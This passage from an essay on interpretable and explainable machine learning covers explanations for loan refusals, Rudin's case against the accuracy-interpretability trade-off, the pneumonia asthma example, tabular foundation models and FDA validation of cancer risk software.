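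Huang and Grote are therefore pessimistic about counterfactuals as organisations now provide them. They propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own choosing, with help from case workers who know the law and the subject. Organisations would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information about other people.

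Another of their examples shows how an explanation can lead someone to an overlooked fact. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets can cause iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron, so he now knows to tell the hospital about it. This gives him good grounds for a review, but not for an automatic reversal, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, and a doctor might decide that the prediction was right.

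Both papers conclude that a single standard explanation is not enough, and both would let people test their own inputs. They differ on how much weight to give a strange explanation. If most models make errors on inputs similar to most people's, a very low threshold for review would include nearly every refusal. A lender could check whether the threshold is too low by recording how often reviews prompted by strange explanations change the decision.

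### Who has to prove the point?

Under both proposals, the refused person has to find evidence of a mistake. Górski wants lenders to add a legal justification to the technical explanation, which would shift more of the burden to the lenders. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons for a decision but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to say that about a credit score either.

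The justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. It would also say which kinds of data the lender used, why they were relevant and how the score affected the decision. This would be especially helpful when the lender has overlooked a fact. For example, a borrower who learns that the lender considered their income unstable could send a new permanent contract.

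But the lender that refused a loan of 1,344 and would have approved one of 1,382 could hardly defend the difference, so it might cite the applicant's credit history instead. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by logical rules because the models sometimes produce false statements. That could make it even easier to produce convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

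The comparison with a judge also depends on whether a decision can be reversed when the reasons for it are wrong. A higher court can set aside a judgment if its reasoning is faulty. Unless a loan refusal can be reversed in the same way, a lender could answer each successful objection with a new reason.

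## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

A lender with an interpretable model would not have to reconstruct its reasons for refusing an applicant, because the model would show them. The usual argument against such models is that they predict less accurately. If a black box detects more cancers or correctly predicts more defaults, replacing it could lead to more deaths or greater financial losses.

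The statistician Leo Breiman made this argument famous in a 2001 essay about "two cultures" in statistics. In one, statisticians assume a fairly simple process behind the data and estimate its parameters. In the other, which Breiman defended, they judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) summarises Breiman's view that machine learning has two aims, to predict outcomes for new cases and to learn how the inputs relate to the outcome. Breiman thought these aims often conflicted, because random forests, which are large ensembles of decision trees, predicted extremely well but were almost impossible to interpret.

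In 2016, DARPA treated the conflict between accuracy and interpretability as common knowledge. Its call for proposals for the Explainable AI programme included a chart with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. It is also unclear which algorithms a chart based on real data should compare. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mostly measure the progress of machine learning between those years.

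### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of prior offences. On such data, Rudin says, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if analysts prepare the inputs properly. Changing an algorithm's settings can matter more than switching algorithms. Published comparisons may exaggerate the differences, because journals often reject papers that report small gains. This encourages researchers to choose favourable datasets and put little effort into tuning the methods they hope to beat.

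In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models and the explained black boxes were equally accurate on FICO's data.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because analysts who understand a model can find and fix faults in the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models were ultimately simple ones with meaningful inputs.

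This is one project, described by someone who worked on it. Post-hoc explanations can expose faults too, as when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on message headers. But a developer who sees a strange LIME explanation still has to check whether it accurately describes the model, whereas a strange rule in a rule list is certainly part of the model.

### Adding a penalty for size

A simple way to get a short model is to build a complicated one and cut pieces off, but this usually loses accuracy. Newer methods search for the best short model directly. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin gives the objective

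$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)\right)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the model $f$ gets wrong. The second is a penalty for each rule, or for each leaf of a tree. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. With 1,000 training cases, that means correcting at least ten mistakes. Here are three invented rule lists for predicting default:

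| Rule list | Error rate | Total if $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Total if $\lambda$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rules | 20% | 0.230 | 0.203 |
| 5 rules | 17% | **0.220** | 0.175 |
| 20 rules | 15% | 0.350 | **0.170** |

The larger penalty produces a model with five rules, and the smaller one produces a model with 20, because removing another two points of error then outweighs the penalty for 15 more rules. The developer therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and can set the penalty low enough to give up very little.

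Finding the best rule list is computationally hard because checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe. Older algorithms add conditions one at a time and then prune the unhelpful ones, taking whatever step looks best at the moment. Because they do not search for the best list overall, they may use 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS, which produced the three rules for predicting rearrest in Broward County, uses theorems to discard whole families of lists that cannot contain the best one. It found the best list for that dataset in under a minute.

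A scoring system is another old form of interpretable model. It adds up a few whole-number points, and a higher total means a higher risk. Doctors have created hundreds of them by hand. A transparent score can still be prejudiced. An early example from criminal justice, published in 1928, gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

Good point values for a scoring system are hard to find. If ten inputs can each get a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are $21^{10}$, or about 17 trillion, possible systems. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to produce an inaccurate system. RiskSLIM, an algorithm from Rudin's group, searches the whole-number systems directly, with a penalty for each input used. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before using RiskSLIM.

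Additive models allow more flexibility. They give each input its own curve in place of a fixed number of points, and the more elaborate ones also include a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of inputs $i$ and $j$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no joint effects. The software learns each curve from the data, usually with many small decision trees, and draws the curves as graphs and the joint effects as heatmaps.

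A person can calculate a prediction from the graphs. In the pneumonia model described next, the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −0.85, which is a risk of about 30%.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

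A less accurate rule-based model had learned the pattern described earlier, that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so using the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have learned to rate pregnant women as low risk if those women had received unusually aggressive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

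Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, using 46 inputs and ten of their 1,035 possible pairs. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a later AAAS talk, adds heart disease to the list and suggests that the 1990s networks had also learned these patterns without anyone noticing. An expert can delete the term for such a pattern from the additive model or redraw its curve.

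The additive model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, random forests or boosted trees on these patients. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model roughly matched them.

The case shows that the most accurate model on past data may not be the best one to use. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC on the test patients, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The model would therefore probably score better on an ordinary accuracy test with the dangerous rule left in. Deleting the term may also not be enough, since patients with asthma may have other recorded conditions that still lower their predicted risk. And someone has to recognise a problem before they can correct it. The asthma curve is easy to question, but the same model shows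 a small jump in risk at age 86 that Caruana and colleagues could not explain. The jump may reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an accident of the data.

### When many models fit equally well

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. For a given dataset, consider all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

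The set of models that fit the same data about equally well is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if this set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes a simple model.

Limited data make the set larger. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the data may not clearly separate models whose accuracy differs by one point. Randomness in the outcome has a similar effect. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on later events, such as a divorce, that no model can predict from an application form, however complex the model is. Rudin also treats similar performance by very different algorithms on the same data as a sign that the set is large.

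The argument shows that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, not that one must. A million slight variations of one complicated network could all be equally accurate, and none of them simple. The argument therefore requires that the equally accurate models make varied predictions, and even then Rudin says only that the set "probably" contains a simple model. There is less reason to expect one where the outcome depends on a complicated pattern with little randomness, as in recognising an object in a photograph.

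A large set of equally accurate models also creates the problem of predictive multiplicity, because the interpretable model may refuse a loan to people whom a black box in the set would approve. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. But the choice affects who gets a loan, so an organisation should be able to justify it by more than overall accuracy.

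### What a gap in AUC costs a lender

Some recent credit studies do find a clear gap in accuracy. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. An AUC of 0.734 means that, given one random borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model would rank the defaulter as riskier 73.4% of the time.

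Suppose the lender approves the safest 8,000 of 10,000 applicants. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, about 840 of the approved borrowers would default with logistic regression and about 715 with the neural network. That is roughly 120 fewer defaults for the same number of loans, which is enough to matter to a lender.

The neural network also treated groups less equally. For a marginalised group, the disparate-impact ratio (the group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants) was 0.67 with logistic regression and 0.58 with the network, though the inputs did not include sensitive attributes. Alcarva used one method of reducing the disparity to raise the network's ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765. So a black box with this correction can be more accurate and more equal in its approvals than an uncorrected interpretable model.

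Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, made a much broader comparison of 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The most accurate was TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network that its developers trained on a vast number of artificial tables. Given a table of a lender's past loans and their outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new loans without further training. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method, and 0.715 for logistic regression. It beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

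Neither study tested a modern additive model, however, and the older results from Caruana and colleagues show why this matters. Besides pneumonia, they predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Additive model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Return to hospital | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
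| Default, 14 datasets | 0.715 | not tested | 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |
| Default, one lender | 0.734 | not tested | 0.792 (neural network) |

On the hospital returns, logistic regression trailed boosted trees by 0.03. The additive model, which is also interpretable, closed nearly all of that gap, so little of it was due to interpretability. The credit gaps are larger, and these two studies don't show how much of them an additive model would close. They show that logistic regression is less accurate, but not that every interpretable model would be.

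The more relevant comparison is in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), where Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there was "no strict trade-off", but an additive model could still be slightly less accurate on some datasets. Under the assumptions above, a loss of 0.01 in AUC would mean about 20 more defaults among the 8,000 loans. The study also predates TabPFN-3, which has raised the accuracy that an interpretable model has to match.

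### Clinical tables and foundation models

Medical comparisons from 2026 vary more from one dataset to the next. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), logistic regression came within 0.016 of TabPFN on eight of nine classification tasks and slightly beat it on two of those. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, logistic regression scored 0.688 and TabPFN 0.818. A hospital could therefore use logistic regression for most of these tasks with little or no loss of accuracy, but the loss would be much larger on the kidney data.

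Foundation models do not always perform best either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight clinical datasets. TabPFN-3 did better on the diabetes and heart disease data, but the boosted-tree program XGBoost led by about 0.03 on the intensive-care datasets MIMIC and eICU. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost tended to shrink as the datasets grew. TabPFN-3's AUC was 0.700 against CatBoost's 0.677 with 750 loans, and 0.763 against 0.754 with 30,000 loans. A lender with a new product and few past loans has the most to gain from a foundation model.

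AUC also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate, which matters to lenders and doctors. It depends only on how the model ranks cases, so a model can have a high AUC while all its probabilities are too low. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 credit datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. A bank can often correct such an error afterwards, but if it sets prices or reserves from the raw probabilities, it could lose money even with the model that ranks cases best.

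Researchers are also trying to make neural networks for tabular data easier to inspect. *XNNTab* (2025) extracts interpretable features from such a network. It beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, though it only matched logistic regression on one and was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on another. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model's accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the original's. A loan officer could see which past borrowers had counted most towards a refusal, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

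### Images, text and raw signals

Deep networks have a much clearer advantage when the inputs are pixels, words or sound. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about individual pixels would be neither accurate nor helpful. The model must first construct useful features, which deep networks do very well. Rudin accepts that they bring major gains in computer vision. In credit, Baesens and colleagues cite the view that deep learning's main potential lies in new kinds of data, such as text, rather than in better scores from the usual tabular data.

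Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network. A prototype network, developed by Chen, Li and colleagues, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, it might match the head to a typical sparrow's head and the throat to a typical throat. It scores each similarity, multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. The comparisons shown to the user are the ones the network used, so they are not post-hoc. Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

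Prototype networks are interpretable in a weaker sense than scoring systems. A deep network still computes how similar two parts are, and the user cannot see whether the match was based on the shape of the head, its colour or the lighting. Concept bottleneck models have the same limitation, since only their last step is readable. In the ultrasound study of foetal age described earlier, seeing comparisons of this kind did not significantly improve clinicians' estimates. Prototype networks are therefore good evidence that image models can become *partly* interpretable without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence that people benefit.

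### What would a fair comparison require?

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as still contentious. Those who doubt it say it seldom shows up in practice, largely because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability. Counting rules works as a measure for rule lists, but nobody can say how many rules are as hard to follow as one curve. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms. They argue that it remains intelligible because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, but a doctor would need weeks to check the whole model. A comparison should state what people must be able to do with the model, such as find a wrong input or predict the effect of a change, and test whether they can.

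An accuracy comparison should also include several strong interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Nor could it reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. A developer who tries only one decision tree therefore learns very little about how accurate an interpretable model could be. Trying several methods takes more computing time, because those that optimise for small models are slower to train, but the extra time is minor for a model that will judge thousands of patients or borrowers.

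A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning effort and the same access to improved data. If analysts find a data error by reading an additive model, they should correct it for the black box too, but count the discovery as an advantage of the additive model. The test cases should come from a later period or another hospital, and the results should include the margin of error and express any gap in accuracy in practical terms, such as extra defaults or missed diagnoses. As the asthma case shows, someone also has to check that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

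### Should the law bar unnecessary black boxes?

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box could then count as false advertising. A weaker version of the proposal would allow black boxes but require organisations that introduce them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

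Companies would lose income, since few customers would pay a licence fee for three published rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public, and admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that people should benefit from improving a good score, as when someone pays off debt and becomes a safer borrower. This argument works for debt but not for fraud detection, where criminals could use a published rule to avoid being caught.

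The ban would be hard to enforce because it leaves the company selling a black box to search for an interpretable model that performs as well. That company has no reason to look hard, and can point to a badly tuned decision tree as proof that no such model exists. The reporting rule has the same weakness unless outsiders can check the result. In FICO's competition, outside researchers with access to the data produced an interpretable model that did as well as a black box, which the organisers had not expected. Regulators could require companies to hold similar competitions, giving independent teams access to their data under confidentiality rules.

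A regulator would also have to decide what counts as equal performance. If it demanded an exact tie, a company could defend a black box with a lead of 0.001 in AUC, which might be due to chance. If it tolerated a loss of 0.05, the lender in Alcarva's study might have to accept around a hundred extra defaults for every 8,000 loans. For recidivism scores, the ban looks justified on present evidence, since secret scores have shown no clear advantage over simple rules. For credit, there is still no decisive comparison between foundation models and well-built additive models, so the reporting rule is the better first step.

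*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. Rudin assumed that an organisation could choose between a black box and an interpretable model, but many public bodies, hospitals and legal services are now building their work around large language models. Leonelli writes, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Rudin's proposal therefore covers a shrinking share of the systems in use, though this does not refute it, because it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists.

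Leonelli's alternative is to split the task. For a benefit claim, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, would then assess eligibility and send inconsistent facts back to be rechecked. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any part of it. Leonelli has not tested the design and acknowledges that translating free text into the network's variables remains unsolved. If the language model misread a payslip, the answer could be wrong even if the rest of the reasoning was clear. But the claimant would see the wrong income among the listed facts and could use the payslip to correct it.

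## Can testing take the place of explanation?

A hospital could rely on a black box because tests show that it works, even if no one can explain it. Doctors already use some drugs on this basis. The philosopher Alex John London notes that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium helps people with mood disorders. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black-box models, calls this comparison the best objection to its own position.

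London also thinks that evidence that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory of why it works. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed that this made recurrence less likely. They could have given any patient a convincing explanation for the operation, but trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

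Requiring explanations may also hold models to a higher standard than people. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that intensive-care doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition, which they can't fully explain. If a well-tested model made fewer mistakes than those doctors, refusing to use it because it was opaque could lead to more deaths.

### Explanations of single predictions

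In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors argued against using post-hoc explanations to justify a prediction about one patient. They accepted that explanations can help people examine how a model behaves in general, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). But a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, and has to rely on intuition.

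People's intuitions tend to favour the model. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, cite the 2021 article for the point that people assume the model relied on whatever they would have considered important themselves. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's worry that people find explainable models more trustworthy even when they are less accurate. Explanations are also rarely backed by the kind of evidence that exists for models. A hospital may know from testing that a model misses 8% of cancers, but it seldom knows how often the heatmaps are wrong.

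Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds. This only partly answers the objection, because a doctor who knows what glucose means still can't tell whether the model relied on it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims more broadly that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together. The trials described earlier give that claim weak support at best.

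### Verification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing post-hoc explanation with verification. Experts in each field would set standard tests, certify the models that pass, record their accuracy in different settings and let other qualified experts challenge the results. Patients rely on prescriptions because they trust doctors and pharmacists who know the evidence, and they would rely on certified models in much the same way. Developers would still use tools such as SHAP and LIME to study and repair models, under the name "model-centered interpretability", but would stop presenting the results to patients or borrowers as the reasons for a decision.

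The group also argues that post-hoc explanation contradicts itself. Rudin argues that a complete explanation could replace the black box. The group adds that a partial explanation would need a third model to explain how it relates to the black box, and so on without end. This doesn't follow, because a partial explanation can be useful without a further one.

A more practical difficulty is that "verification" covers both certifying a model from its record and having an expert check each output before anyone relies on it. A radiologist can check a suspected fracture by looking at the X-ray. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast for one patient this way, so people who use such forecasts depend entirely on the certification. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert panels could be biased, cause delays or be controlled by powerful interests.

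### What would adequate testing involve?

US regulators already accept some models without explanations. In July 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which uses a deep network to estimate from biopsy slides how likely a man's prostate cancer is to spread or kill him within ten years. The agency's conditions for this type of software include:

- clinical results from representative patients whose data the developer did not use to build the model
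- separate results for relevant groups of patients
- evidence that repeated measurements agree
- a label that describes when the software may fail.

Artera validated its prostate cancer model in several phase 3 trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Artera gets FDA okay for prostate cancer AI*. One of them, STAMPEDE, was set up to test treatments, not software. Data from such trials let researchers compare the model's forecasts with what happened to the participants. These comparisons do not explain individual predictions.

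The FDA (2026) cleared a similar program, ArteraAI Breast, on 4 May. Doctors receive a risk score, a category (low or high) and the rates at which cancer spread in the validation study. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no explanation among the outputs, but it describes the evidence in detail. Gaps in that evidence show how much thorough testing requires.

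The first requirement is to test at several outside hospitals. Artera developed the model on data from 11,935 patients, most of them from clinical trials, and validated it on 1,271 patients at three US sites. One site supplied 81% of those patients and another only 54, so the study can't show much about how performance varies between hospitals.

Testers also need enough patients in each group. The table gives the share of patients whose cancer spread to distant parts of the body within ten years, with 95% confidence intervals:

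| Patients | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| All (1,271) | 2.8% (1.6–4.7) | 16.6% (12.8–21.5) |
| White (1,069) | 2.8% (1.6–5.1) | 20.1% (15.3–26.3) |
| African American (140) | 3.2% (0.8–12.3) | 6.4% (2.4–16.1) |
| Other or unknown (62) | 0% (0–10.7) | 3.3% (0.5–21.4) |

The model clearly separates white patients into two groups with different risks. For African American patients, the intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the results don't show whether the model works. Six of these patients had a cancer that spread. A study would need roughly 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3.2% and 6.4%, and this one had 77 and 63.

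The validation study was retrospective, meaning that researchers applied the model to past patients whose outcomes they could look up. It shows that the model can sort patients by risk, but not that patients live longer when their doctors use it. To test that, researchers would need a prospective trial in which some doctors see the model's output and others do not, and would then follow the patients.

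Breast cancer screening has moved further in this direction. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI model picked out women who had a high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI scan. The trial tested a whole procedure and measured its results for patients, so it is closer to a drug trial than Artera's study was. It shows that MRI helps the women the model selects, but not that the model selects better than another method would. A £10 million programme in England will test AI-assisted screening on nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

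Testing has to continue after release, because patients, equipment and treatments change even if the software does not. A hospital must wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast, so it should watch for early signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients rated high risk. Treatment also distorts the results, as it does with warnings of kidney injury. If doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively, an accurate model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Developers often use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when conditions change, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that these explanations are too unstable and poorly validated for that purpose.

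### What a good test result leaves open

Test data can share the faults of the training data, as with the portable X-rays. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed a test on past records from any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. A prospective trial in which the model decided whom to send home would probably have exposed the fault, but only by harming patients.

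A model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy for one person. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 891 of 900 typical patients (99%) but only 59 of 100 unusual ones (59%). An unusual patient who hears that the model is 95% accurate will be far too confident in it. A post-hoc explanation wouldn't necessarily correct this, but testing the model separately on unusual patients would.

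Artera's tests also showed that a patient's risk category can depend on where the tissue sample is scanned. Three laboratories each scanned 50 samples on five days. With one type of scanner, 47 samples received the same category every time. Another sample came out as low risk in eight scans and high risk in seven, with one laboratory getting "low" on all five days and another getting "high" on all five. Repeated testing is a good way to find such cases, but the patient benefits only if the doctor learns that the result is close to the cut-off.

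### How far does the drug comparison hold?

The comparison with drugs works best in medicine, though even there a model transfers less reliably between hospitals than a drug does. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports that a model's performance can fall sharply at another hospital in the same city if the patients or equipment differ. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare models with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because operators must know how the machines can fail. This comparison supports training users and documenting a model's weaknesses more than explaining every prediction.

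Drugs and diagnostic models are meant to serve the patient, who can usually refuse them. A judge uses a risk score partly to protect other people, and the defendant can't refuse the consequences. Risk scores are also harder to test, because nobody can observe whether a person in prison would have offended if released. Courts could give scores to randomly chosen judges and compare the results. That would show whether the scores improve decisions on average, but Glenn Rodríguez wouldn't have learned from it that a wrong answer on a form had raised his score.

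Afroogh and colleagues write that a system would need no explanation in practice if it were always right. That is plausible for a diagnosis, but a defendant can accept that a prediction is accurate and still argue that it is unfair to base a longer sentence on it. To make that argument, the defendant has to know what the prediction was based on.

Reasons can serve the same purpose in medicine when patients compete for something scarce. *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to London, argues that fair procedures require explainable models when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Babic and colleagues consider the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare overstated, but they would sometimes accept a less accurate interpretable model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness" (quoted by Pearson in the trade publication HealthExec). So a patient may not need reasons for a model's reading of a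 biopsy, but has a much stronger claim to them when a model helps decide who gets an organ.

In finance, whether testing can take the place of explanation depends on the task. A bank that uses a model to forecast its own losses can compare the forecasts with the results. According to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability for a system matters more than having a person supervise each decision.

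Loan refusals are harder to test, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them, at the risk of extra defaults. Even with excellent results, the lender would still have to give refused US applicants specific reasons.

### Explanations as a way to find faults

Explanations might still be useful to developers and auditors, even if they do little for doctors, defendants and borrowers. Ghassemi and Afroogh both allow for this possibility, and the companies Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly used explanations this way. A test can reveal only the faults that affect its results, and a prospective trial is an expensive way to discover an obvious fault. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial and to decide which patient characteristics to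 balance between the trial's groups.

But a strange pattern can be correct, as Selbst and Barocas warned, and the surgeons' plausible theory about removing tissue was wrong. An odd explanation is therefore a better reason to test the model further than to abandon it.

Explanations have helped people find some hidden faults. LIME exposed a text classifier's reliance on message headers, and heatmaps drew attention to the printed labels on X-rays. But these successes don't show how many faults explanations miss. To measure that, researchers have to build models with known faults and see whether people can find them. Kim and colleagues did this with captioned pictures, and online workers who looked at heatmaps did barely better than guessing. Developers know more than online workers, but Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues showing that even trained professionals can misread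 tools such as SHAP or trust them too much.

An explanation can also leave developers unsure where a fault lies. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that chose the protocol for brain scans. The model did much worse when researchers deleted the words highlighted by integrated gradients, which suggested that the attributions were faithful. Yet experts found that the highlighted words were often generic and that the attributions missed details that should have decided the choice. Either the model was relying on the wrong words, as the explanation showed, or the attributions had missed part of what the model used. Changing the clinical details while leaving the generic words alone would help to show which was true.

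Another of their examples is meant to show that explanations hide faults. Some software for detecting toxic language flags harmless posts that mention groups such as Muslims. Afroogh and colleagues say an explanation would list the group's name as an important feature and so hide the problem. It might hide the problem from a moderator, who could take the explanation as confirmation that the post was offensive, but a developer who saw "Muslims" at the top of the list for a harmless post would have found the fault.
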